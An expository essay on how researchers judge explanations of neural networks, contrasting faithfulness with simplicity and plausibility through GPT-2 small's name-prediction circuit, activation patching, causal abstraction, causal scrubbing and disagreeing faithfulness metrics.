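# Criteria for faithful and simple explanations of neural network behaviour, and how researchers weigh them

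## What counts as an explanation of a neural network

An explanation of a neural network is a claim about why the network behaves as it does on stated inputs. It may take the form of a list of the input words that mattered most, a diagram of a few internal parts, or a short algorithm in plain English. The field that produces such explanations is called interpretability. Its mechanistic branch studies and alters a network's internal computations, while other approaches may examine only inputs and outputs. Researchers judge explanations chiefly by simplicity and faithfulness (how accurately an explanation represents what the network does or computes). They have no agreed procedure for combining these criteria into an overall judgment, and people who disagree about an explanation are sometimes discussing different claims.

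Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can read every number in a network and repeat any computation exactly, and still not know why the network handles new cases as it does. They treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and a good explanation as a kind of compression that is shorter than the observations and lets someone predict more of them. They concede that compression alone is not enough. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but doesn't help anyone understand it.

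The running example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that predicts the next word of a text. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Given a text in which Mary and John go to the store and which breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain why. It found that the model preferred the recipient's name to the giver's 99.3% of the time on 100,000 sentences of this type.

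### The parts of a network and how to interfere with them

Weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh from each input. GPT-2 small first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Its 12 attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and from the last total the network computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because the components contribute by addition, a researcher can ask how much one particular head added to the score of "Mary". (A rescaling step makes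 the sums slightly inexact.)

Single neurons, the individual numbers inside a component, are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that go with one concept, such as "this name has occurred before". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the literature uses "feature" both for the internal pattern and for the thing in the input that the pattern represents. Here it means the internal pattern, except in the older phrase "feature attribution", where a feature is a piece of the input.

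Looking at activations shows what varies together. To find out what the output depends on, researchers change part of the computation. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with another value, and see what changes. The crudest version sets the contribution to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they substituted an average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps the information about grammar.

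Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one text and saves its activations, then runs it on a second text while replacing a chosen activation with the saved one (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, the first text could be a version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John", and the second could be the original sentence. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second shifts the prediction from "Mary" towards "John", the head carried something the answer depends on.

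The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Putting an activation from the altered text into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while restoring one original activation in a run on the altered text tests whether it was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components feeding a third. Restoring one component has no effect if the third needs both, and breaking one has no effect if either is enough. The second situation occurs in GPT-2 small, where some heads start copying the recipient's name only after an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it, so a component can matter and still look dispensable. Patching can also make a component look more important than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses a case in which patching changed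 the answer through a route that the network had not been using before the intervention.

### The main forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input word a number for its influence on the output. The simplest way to get one is to delete a word and record how far the score of "Mary" falls. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, instead exploit the additive structure of the network. They trace the final scores back to the input words and compute, for each word *s*,

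contribution of *s* to "Mary" over "John" = (contribution of *s* to the score of "Mary") − (contribution of *s* to the score of "John").

They then graded attribution methods by how high each one ranked the word that a linguistic rule picks out as the evidence. For sentences like the Mary and John one, the rule picks the first "Mary". Their method did better than the gradient-based and deletion-based alternatives. In one example about "has" and "have", those alternatives missed the decisive noun and disagreed with each other. But the grading assumes that the network relies on the same word a linguist would, so it is close to a test of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. The assumption seems doubtful for GPT-2 small, because the mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe depends heavily on the second "John".

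A selected rationale omits the numbers and keeps only the words claimed to be enough for the prediction. In the example, these might be "Mary", "John" and "John gave". Neither an attribution nor a rationale describes how the network gets from the words to the answer.

A circuit does. It is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentence has 26 attention heads, and three groups do most of the work:

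- Duplicate Token heads act at the second "John". They look back to the first one and record that the name has come up before.
- S-Inhibition heads carry that record to the end of the text, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name Mover heads copy whichever name they are still attending to, which is "Mary".

Each of these descriptions can be tested separately. For the copying step, the researchers fed names through the Name Mover heads and checked whether the same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

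A circuit can have parts other than attention heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces how "circuit" first meant connections between features, then connections between components, and lately, in some work, connections between features found by a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that produces a feature dictionary. It learns to rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary *D*, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *z* lists how strongly each entry is present and consists mostly of zeros. In the standard version, training minimises

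‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the entries in use, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. An explanation of this form names the entries active at the end of the Mary and John sentence, attaches a concept to each, and claims that the answer depends on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on an Alice and Bob version of the task in which patching dictionary features brought the output to a given closeness to its target with fewer patches than a standard statistical decomposition needed.

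That is encouraging, but the entries are still only candidates. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) tests such dictionaries on this task in GPT-2 small and reports two failures: a concept that mattered to the output was obscured by slightly stronger ones, and a simple yes-or-no property was split into many small features.

The last form is a high-level algorithm that researchers claim the network carries out. For the running example, Wang and colleagues propose one that collects the names so far, removes any that appeared twice and answers with the remaining name. Many other algorithms also produce "Mary", such as "answer with the first name", though testing that one on a sentence that mentions John first would show it is wrong. "Count how often each name occurs and answer with the rarest" gives the same answers as the proposed algorithm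 on every sentence of this type, so testing outputs cannot distinguish the two. That requires evidence from inside the network, so the claim needs a mapping from the algorithm's steps to the network's parts. Here the three steps correspond to the three groups of heads. Whether a faithful explanation must match the internal steps or only the outputs depends on how faithfulness is defined.

### Four parts of an explanatory claim

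Each of these explanations covers a specific behaviour, not how GPT-2 small works in general. Its claim has four parts: the behaviour, the inputs, the level of detail, and the alternative it is contrasted with. Authors often leave one or two of these unstated.

Even a description as simple as "GPT-2 small answers 'Mary'" can refer to more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56 (odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the recipient), and the probability of the recipient's name among all possible next tokens, which averaged only 49%. The model therefore strongly favours "Mary" over "John" but gives about half the probability to other tokens. A circuit could explain the gap without explaining why the model produces a name at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current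 methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour over many tokens remains difficult to summarise.

The inputs in this case were sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the texts tested. Some explanations are narrower by design. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which must recover performance on a whole dataset, from circuits for one query, which trace how the network reached a particular answer.

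Williams and colleagues argue that a network, like an organism, has no single correct decomposition, and that the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to do. This seems right, but researchers still need to state the level they chose, and a claim at that level can still be false. The 26-head circuit, for example, is a claim about attention heads with all the MLPs left running. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task, so the circuit should not be read as the complete mechanism.

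The contrast is the part that is easiest to miss. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show that the reasons why GPT-2 predicts that someone should stop the dog from "barking" differ according to whether the alternative is "crying" or "walking". Likewise, "why 'Mary' and not 'John'?" calls for an account of the repeated name, while "why 'Mary' and not 'Alice'?" might need only the fact that Alice never appears. In a patching experiment the second text sets the contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda list several choices, which carry over to the running example like this:

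| Names in the first half, then the giver | Right answer | What patching between this text and the original traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; Mary gives | John | The recipient's name and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary; Mary gives | John | The recipient's name, but not its place, which is still first |
| Mary and John; Alice gives | None | Whether any name has occurred twice |

Researchers would detect a head that tracks only the position of the recipient's name if they used the first text, but not if they used the second. Two teams using different texts could therefore publish contradictory results that are both correct.

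The claim behind the circuit is roughly that, on sentences from these templates, GPT-2 small scores the recipient's name above the giver's because these 26 heads act in these roles, given the rest of the network as it is.

### Criteria, measures and weights

Researchers judge claims like that one by six criteria, among others. Wang and colleagues used the first three for their circuit. The other three come from the philosophy of science, where people usually start from Thomas Kuhn's list of standards for choosing between theories.

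- Faithfulness: the explanation accurately represents what the network does or computes.
- Completeness: it leaves out nothing the behaviour depends on.
- Minimality: it contains nothing the behaviour does not depend on.
- Simplicity: it is short, or has few parts.
- Scope: it covers a wide range of inputs, behaviours or networks.
- Fruitfulness: it predicts or enables things it was not built to account for.

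To calculate how well an explanation meets a criterion, a researcher needs a measure (or operationalisation), which is a formula or procedure that turns the criterion into a number. A criterion can usually be measured in several ways. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these can rank the same explanations differently. By number of entities, the three-step algorithm is far simpler than the 26-head circuit. By number of bits it might not be, since "name" and "occurred twice" take few bits to write in a code that already contains those ideas and very many in one that contains only matrices. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree. A circuit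 could reproduce the gap between "Mary" and "John" almost perfectly and still get the probability of "Mary" badly wrong.

A weight is how much one criterion counts against another when they conflict. Suppose a second circuit for the same sentences had 60 heads and reproduced the score gap slightly more closely. Two researchers could accept every measurement and still choose different circuits, because one of them would give up some accuracy for a circuit small enough to hold in mind. Running more sentences through GPT-2 small would not change either choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the properties researchers value in an explanation may differ from those they ought to value, which they define as the ones that reliably indicate truth. A survey of the field could therefore show which weights researchers use, but not whether those weights are right.

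When someone says a circuit isn't faithful, they may be making any of three objections, which are easy to confuse. They may mean that it fails on the agreed measure, which an experiment can settle. They may mean that they would have measured the probability of "Mary" instead of the score gap. Or they may think that the 26-head circuit isn't accurate enough, and would have accepted 60 heads for more accuracy.

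## Faithfulness: what an explanation has to match

A faithful explanation accurately describes what a network does or computes. Some researchers require only that it match the network's outputs, while others require that it also match the steps that lead to them.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. One of their examples is a text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it reflects the model's computation.

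Such a generator might write that GPT-2 small answered "Mary" because people don't usually give drinks to themselves. Most readers would accept this explanation, but it doesn't match Wang and colleagues' account, in which the heads suppress whichever name has occurred twice and giving and drinks play no part. A generator that reads only the text and the answer would write the same sentence about any system that answered "Mary", even one that picked a name at random. One can also ask whether the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer matches what the network computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class explanations drawn from such text as explanations of the whole system, not of the network inside it.

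Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. If the judge takes this to be the model's real reason, a convincing but unfaithful one may do the most harm, presumably because a clumsy one would make the judge suspicious.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight is false. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

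They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could recognise the right explanation would not need one. For the same reason, they reject tests that compare an explanation with a human-made answer, such as the word a linguist would pick out. They also want researchers to test models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Many researchers had treated attention weights, which show how strongly a head draws on each position in the text, as ready-made explanations before other work cast doubt on this.

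Jacovi and Goldberg's last proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so they infer that it will depart from the network's reasoning on some inputs. Critics who look for such an input will find one, so every method fails a yes-or-no standard. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. They leave the formula for measuring these degrees to later work.

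### Matching outputs and matching the computation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps. LIME, a popular attribution method, aims only for behavioural faithfulness. It fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained, and its score measures how well their outputs agree. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that LIME therefore gives the same explanation for two networks with identical outputs and different internal structures. LIME's supporters present this as an advantage, because the method works on any model.

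The difference would not matter if networks with the same outputs always reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume they do. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar answers, or that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without defending them, and the first is easy to doubt.

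A table of GPT-2 small's answers to the 100,000 sentences from Wang and colleagues' study would match every output on those sentences, but it would not be a faithful explanation, because GPT-2 small does not work by finding a sentence in a list. Nor could anyone use the table to predict what the model would do with a new sentence, or with its S-Inhibition heads switched off. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise their answers, and for a network like that the table would be the faithful explanation, even if people learned little from it.

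A rule can also agree with a network on every test input and fail on new ones. Suppose a network adds three digits *x*, *y* and *z*, and a researcher tests it only on inputs where *y* equals *z*. The rule "*x* plus twice *y*" matches every output in the test, but on the input (1, 2, 3) it gives 5, while the network gives 6. This refutes the claim that the rule holds for all digits, but not the narrower claim that it matches the network's outputs whenever *y* equals *z*. Even on those inputs, the rule could be wrong about the computation, since the network may never double anything.

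*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model that receives two inputs that are always equal but uses only one of them. The input it uses seems to be the obvious cause of the output, but the post argues that causal theories of explanation do not distinguish it from the other. Researchers can often avoid this problem by testing the network on inputs where the two values differ, though these fall outside the original range.

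An explanation that fails on new inputs may still have been right about the old ones, because the network may have switched to another method. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proves unreliable when the inputs change. The explanation could have been wrong from the start, or the network could have switched methods, and the only way to tell is to examine the computation on both sets of inputs.

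Testing the rationale about drinks requires restating it as a claim about the computation, namely that GPT-2 small represents who is giving and that its answer depends on this representation. None of the roles that Wang and colleagues assign to their 26 heads involves representing who is giving. But their circuit leaves the MLPs running without explaining them, so the rationale is unsupported but not strictly refuted.

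### Causal abstraction

To test a claim about a network's internal steps, researchers need to define what it means for an algorithm to match the network. The most developed definition is causal abstraction, which treats the algorithm and the network as two descriptions of one causal process. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

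Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits. It has three steps:

1. State the algorithm as a set of variables. Here the hypothesis is that the network first computes *s* = *x* + *y*, keeps *z* separately as *w*, and then outputs *s* + *w*.
2. Align each variable with a place in the network. Say that the activations at location *L*₁ stand for *s* and those at *L*₂ stand for *w*.
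3. Change a variable in the algorithm and the matching location in the network, and compare the outputs.

The change in the last step is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. A researcher first runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where it outputs 6. They then run it on (4, 5, 6), save the activations at *L*₁, and run it on (1, 2, 3) again with the saved activations in place. In the algorithm, the same swap replaces *s* = 3 with *s* = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Neither input gives 12 in an ordinary run, so a network that outputs 12 after the swap is behaving as the hypothesis predicts.

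But one swap is not enough. The table gives the prediction of each of several rival hypotheses about what the network stores at *L*₁ and uses later.

| What *L*₁ contributes | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* only | 9 | 9 |
| The finished total | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The second pair of inputs can distinguish a network that adds *x* and *y* first from one that adds *y* and *z* first, but the first pair cannot, because both networks happen to give 12. The hypothesis is established only if the network and the algorithm agree on every pair. With 1,000 possible inputs, that means a million swaps at *L*₁ and another million at *L*₂.

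In their later paper Geiger and colleagues state the general condition. An alignment sorts the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for neurons that the explanation ignores. For every intervention *i* that the alignment covers,

τ(state of the network after *i*) = state of the algorithm after ω(*i*),

where ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

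A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as *x* + *y*, from a network's activations. It can't show whether the network uses that quantity. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention at that location would leave the output unchanged, as in the last row of the table.

Passing the test shows that the output depends on *L*₁ only through the sum of *x* and *y*, but not that the network adds them at *L*₁. If *L*₁ held separate copies of 4 and 5 and a later layer added them, the swap would still give 12, and the condition allows τ to translate the pair (4, 5) into the value 9. Researchers have also proved that several different algorithms can sometimes be aligned with one network. Conversely, a researcher who tries the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that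 is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns.

An explanation can leave out much of a network's detail and still match it exactly at the explanation's own level of detail. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compares two pairs of shapes and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. A three-step algorithm matches the network on every aligned intervention, even though it leaves out 16 of the 24 neurons between input and output. This example weakens Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that explanations must sometimes fail because they lose information.

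An exact match is much harder to find in trained networks. In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to predict whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another, using labels produced by a logical algorithm. The network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test pairs right, and an LSTM, an older design, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed the algorithm's structure but gave no evidence that the LSTM did. The BERT model could not have matched the algorithm perfectly, because its labels differed from the algorithm's on 12% of the test pairs. The comparison would be more informative if the LSTM had learned the task.

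Researchers therefore usually settle for approximate abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. In the weakest case of this causal test, researchers copy activations only from an input into itself, which changes nothing, so the score measures only how often the two outputs normally match.

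Approximate abstraction measures faithfulness by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg called for, but researchers must decide how to compare two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Geiger and colleagues say that the right choices depend on how the explanation will be used, and that safety uses may require a perfect match on some inputs. These choices matter because scores can shift with details of the procedure (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

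### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that is important according to the hypothesis and check for the predicted effect. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues instead replace activations in ways that should not change the behaviour if the hypothesis is true, then check whether it changes.

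Under the hypothesis for the adding network, only the sum of *x* and *y* matters at *L*₁. That sum is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3), so the researcher can replace the activations at *L*₁ with those from (0, 3, 8) or (2, 1, 7), and the output should stay at 6. If *L*₁ really contributed *y* + *z*, the first replacement would bring in 11 instead of 5, and the output would be wrong. The main thing scrubbing adds is that the researcher also replaces every activation that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with one from an unrelated input. Patching a single location leaves the rest of the network running normally, so a pathway that the researcher overlooked can still supply the right answer.

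The result is a comparison of losses, where the loss measures how badly the network does the task:

rise in loss = average loss after scrubbing − average loss before.

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) treats a large rise in loss as a sign that the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect. A small rise is harder to interpret, because the loss is an average and better results on some inputs can offset worse results on others. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of the main tests of this kind and full causal abstraction as the strictest.

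How much scrubbing can detect depends on how finely the researcher divides the hypothesis. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list by different steps. A hypothesis that says only that the network sorts the list will pass whichever procedure the network uses, but scrubbing will disrupt the computation if the hypothesis spells out the stages of quicksort and the network uses mergesort. However, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that scrubbing becomes impractical for fairly complicated hypotheses, because it treats each path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially.

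### Whether networks contain explanations

These tests assume that a network has a computation for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger view, that networks already contain explanations and that the interpreter's job is to extract them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world has regularities, so a description of it can be much shorter than a record of it. An equation and a starting point can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions.
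2. Training data come from the world and inherit its regularities.
3. A network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned or approximated those regularities. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise their examples, but they never learn to generalise.
4. What the network has learned takes the form of internal representations and computations over them. A pattern of activation represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the network uses the information, and if an experimenter can cause a predictable mistake by altering the pattern.
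5. These computations are the reason the network answers as it does, so they amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised version the "ur-explanation".
6. An interpreter's explanation therefore has a target. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations, layer by layer, on the inputs in question.

The first three premises seem unnecessary for the conclusion. A network that had memorised random data would also go through intermediate states, and an explanation could match those states well or badly. Causal abstraction's definition of faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the network has learned anything about the world. The premises do support the hope that a faithful explanation can also be short, because a network that has learned regularities has structure that an explanation can use.

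The argument depends more on the fifth premise, which refers to *the* implicit explanation and so assumes that there is only one. A footnote in the paper refers to an argument for uniqueness, but the cross-reference is blank. If there are several implicit explanations, faithfulness is defined relative to one of them, and two incompatible explanations might each match a different one.

Researchers also need a way to measure how far an explanation is from its target. An intermediate state in the algorithm may be "John has occurred twice", while the activation it should match is a long list of numbers, so someone has to decide how to translate between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a similar view, that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision and under a chosen definition of precision, and that both choices depend on the interpreter's aims. Faithfulness is well defined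 once those choices are made, which is a more modest result than the argument first suggests. Even with a perfectly defined target, people might be unable to explain the network faithfully, since it could rely on concepts they cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption Explanatory Optimism, and they present it as a conjecture without arguing for it.

### Explanations that only predict and control

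Constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed for science in general, sets a weaker standard. On this view, a good theory has to be right about what people can observe, but accepting it does not require believing in the unobservable things it mentions. If we apply this view to networks and add control as an aim, an explanation need only predict what the network will do and help people change it. Researchers could then use the label "S-Inhibition head" to forecast behaviour without having to settle whether the network really inhibits anything.

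Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude this reading from their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to refer to real entities in the network. They say that people who doubt that theoretical entities are real may only be able to offer explanations that aid understanding or prediction. Joshi and colleagues see a similar attitude in the recent turn to "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters work towards measurable goals instead of trying to understand a model's internals.

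The empiricist reading still rules out some explanations. The lookup table predicts every recorded output, but it gives no control, because it doesn't predict what happens when someone disables a head. The rule "*x* plus twice *y*" fails when the digits are unequal. The rationale about drinks might pass if it predicted the model's answers well, and an empiricist who cared only about outputs would then have to accept it.

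But it isn't clear why an empiricist should care only about outputs. The entities in dispute in physics are hard or impossible to observe, whereas researchers can read and change every activation in a neural network. If activations count as observable, an explanation has to predict them too, along with the effect of every swap, and the empiricist's standard comes close to causal abstraction. Realists and empiricists would still disagree about whether features and algorithms exist in the network or are only convenient summaries of its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists must posit because they cannot see them.

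Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two. They ask which quantities the evidence determines, and take the answer to describe what researchers can recover from the network, not what exists in it. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If certain activations in a layer accompany refusals, researchers may say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will still work when someone tries a new way of tricking the model.

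That is a practical objection to stopping at prediction and control, because success on today's tests does not explain when that success will extend to new cases. An empiricist can reply that this is itself a matter of prediction, and that matching the internal steps is worth the effort only if it makes such predictions more reliable. But suppose two algorithms both predicted every activation in GPT-2 small and the result of every possible swap. If there is a single implicit explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, incompatible algorithms could not both match it exactly. Joshi and colleagues would put the two in one class of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish, and a constructive empiricist would see no reason to distinguish them.

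## Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers who agree on what an explanation should match still need a formula for scoring the match. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this happens for attributions and selected rationales, the only forms of explanation they cover. Researchers who score circuits have found a similar problem.

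### Three measures that conflict

These measures all use a score *s*(*x*), the model's support for the output being explained. For the Mary and John sentence, *x* is the text and *s*(*x*) could be the probability of "Mary".

Infidelity applies to an attribution φ. Researchers change the input by some amount *I*, use the attribution to predict how far the score will fall, and compare the prediction with what happens:

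infidelity = average over *I* of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here φ·*I* is the predicted fall: each input feature's attribution times the change in that feature, added up. Low infidelity is good.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a rationale *R*:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* deleted)

Confusingly, low sufficiency is good, because it means the selected words support the prediction almost as well as the whole text. High comprehensiveness is good because deleting words that the prediction depends on should lower the model's score for that prediction. Researchers usually apply either measure to an attribution by taking its highest-ranked features as the rationale.

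Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features. The input to be explained has all four on and a score of 20. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and switching off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. They then compare three attributions. They use the top two features of each attribution as its rationale and calculate infidelity by switching off one feature at a time.

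| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For B, keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Deleting them leaves features 1 and 4, which give 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Every pair of measures conflicts somewhere in the table. A is better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency, better than C on infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness, and B is better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

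The model is fairly ordinary. Switching a feature on never lowers its score, and dividing every score by 20 gives valid probabilities. The reversals come from interactions between features. Features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, but the score is only 1 when no other features are on. If each feature added a fixed amount, the score with *R* kept and the score with *R* deleted would always sum to the full score, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness would rank all rationales the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume, among other things, that contributions are independent, and that assumption fails here.

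A construction like this proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how often they occur. For real models, Shanklin and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tomsett and others, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for saliency maps (attributions, typically over the pixels of an image). They found that the measures did not all capture the same notion of fidelity.

### The parts of a faithfulness score

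To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues split each measure into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which researchers run the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour on each altered input. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation *e* is

Faith(*e*) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; *s*)], with ω drawn from ν,

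where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. They rewrite eight published measures in this form and require each rewritten version to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Six of the eight are enough to show the pattern.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs changed by random amounts | Squared error of the predicted fall, with a minus sign | Average |
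| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with a random set of features replaced | The actual fall, paired with the sum of those features' attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in score | Average (of one case) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features disturbed | Fall in score | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in score, with a minus sign | Average (of one case) |
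| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Inputs with the low-ranked features disturbed | Size of the change in either direction, with a minus sign | Average |

Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve differ only in the comparisons they make. Sufficiency and the prediction gap on unimportant features both involve changing whatever the explanation left out. If the model's score rises after the change, that counts in the explanation's favour under sufficiency but against it under the prediction gap.

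### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They may share a concept that is incomplete, so each person has to fill it in for a particular use. Or they may agree exactly on what to measure but use instruments with different errors.

These findings suggest that the measures share a concept of faithfulness, but an incomplete one. All eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones, so they share a standard of accuracy. This is evidence against the view that they disagree because they rest on rival concepts. The rewritten versions reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the measures define different quantities rather than giving noisy readings of the same one. This is evidence against measurement error as the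 explanation.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the eight measures, is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a rationale can be read as making different claims. The list "Mary", "John", "John gave" might mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to produce it. Likewise, an attribution might be meant to predict the effect of each change, rank the features by importance, or only pick out the top few. The general demand for accuracy doesn't determine which of these claims is meant, so someone has to decide what the explanation is for.

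The four-feature model supports this second argument. Attribution A correctly predicts the effect of switching off each feature alone. Of the three rationales, keeping only features 2 and 3 gives the highest score, and deleting features 3 and 4 lowers it the most. All of these statements are true, so the only remaining question is which one the user wanted to know.

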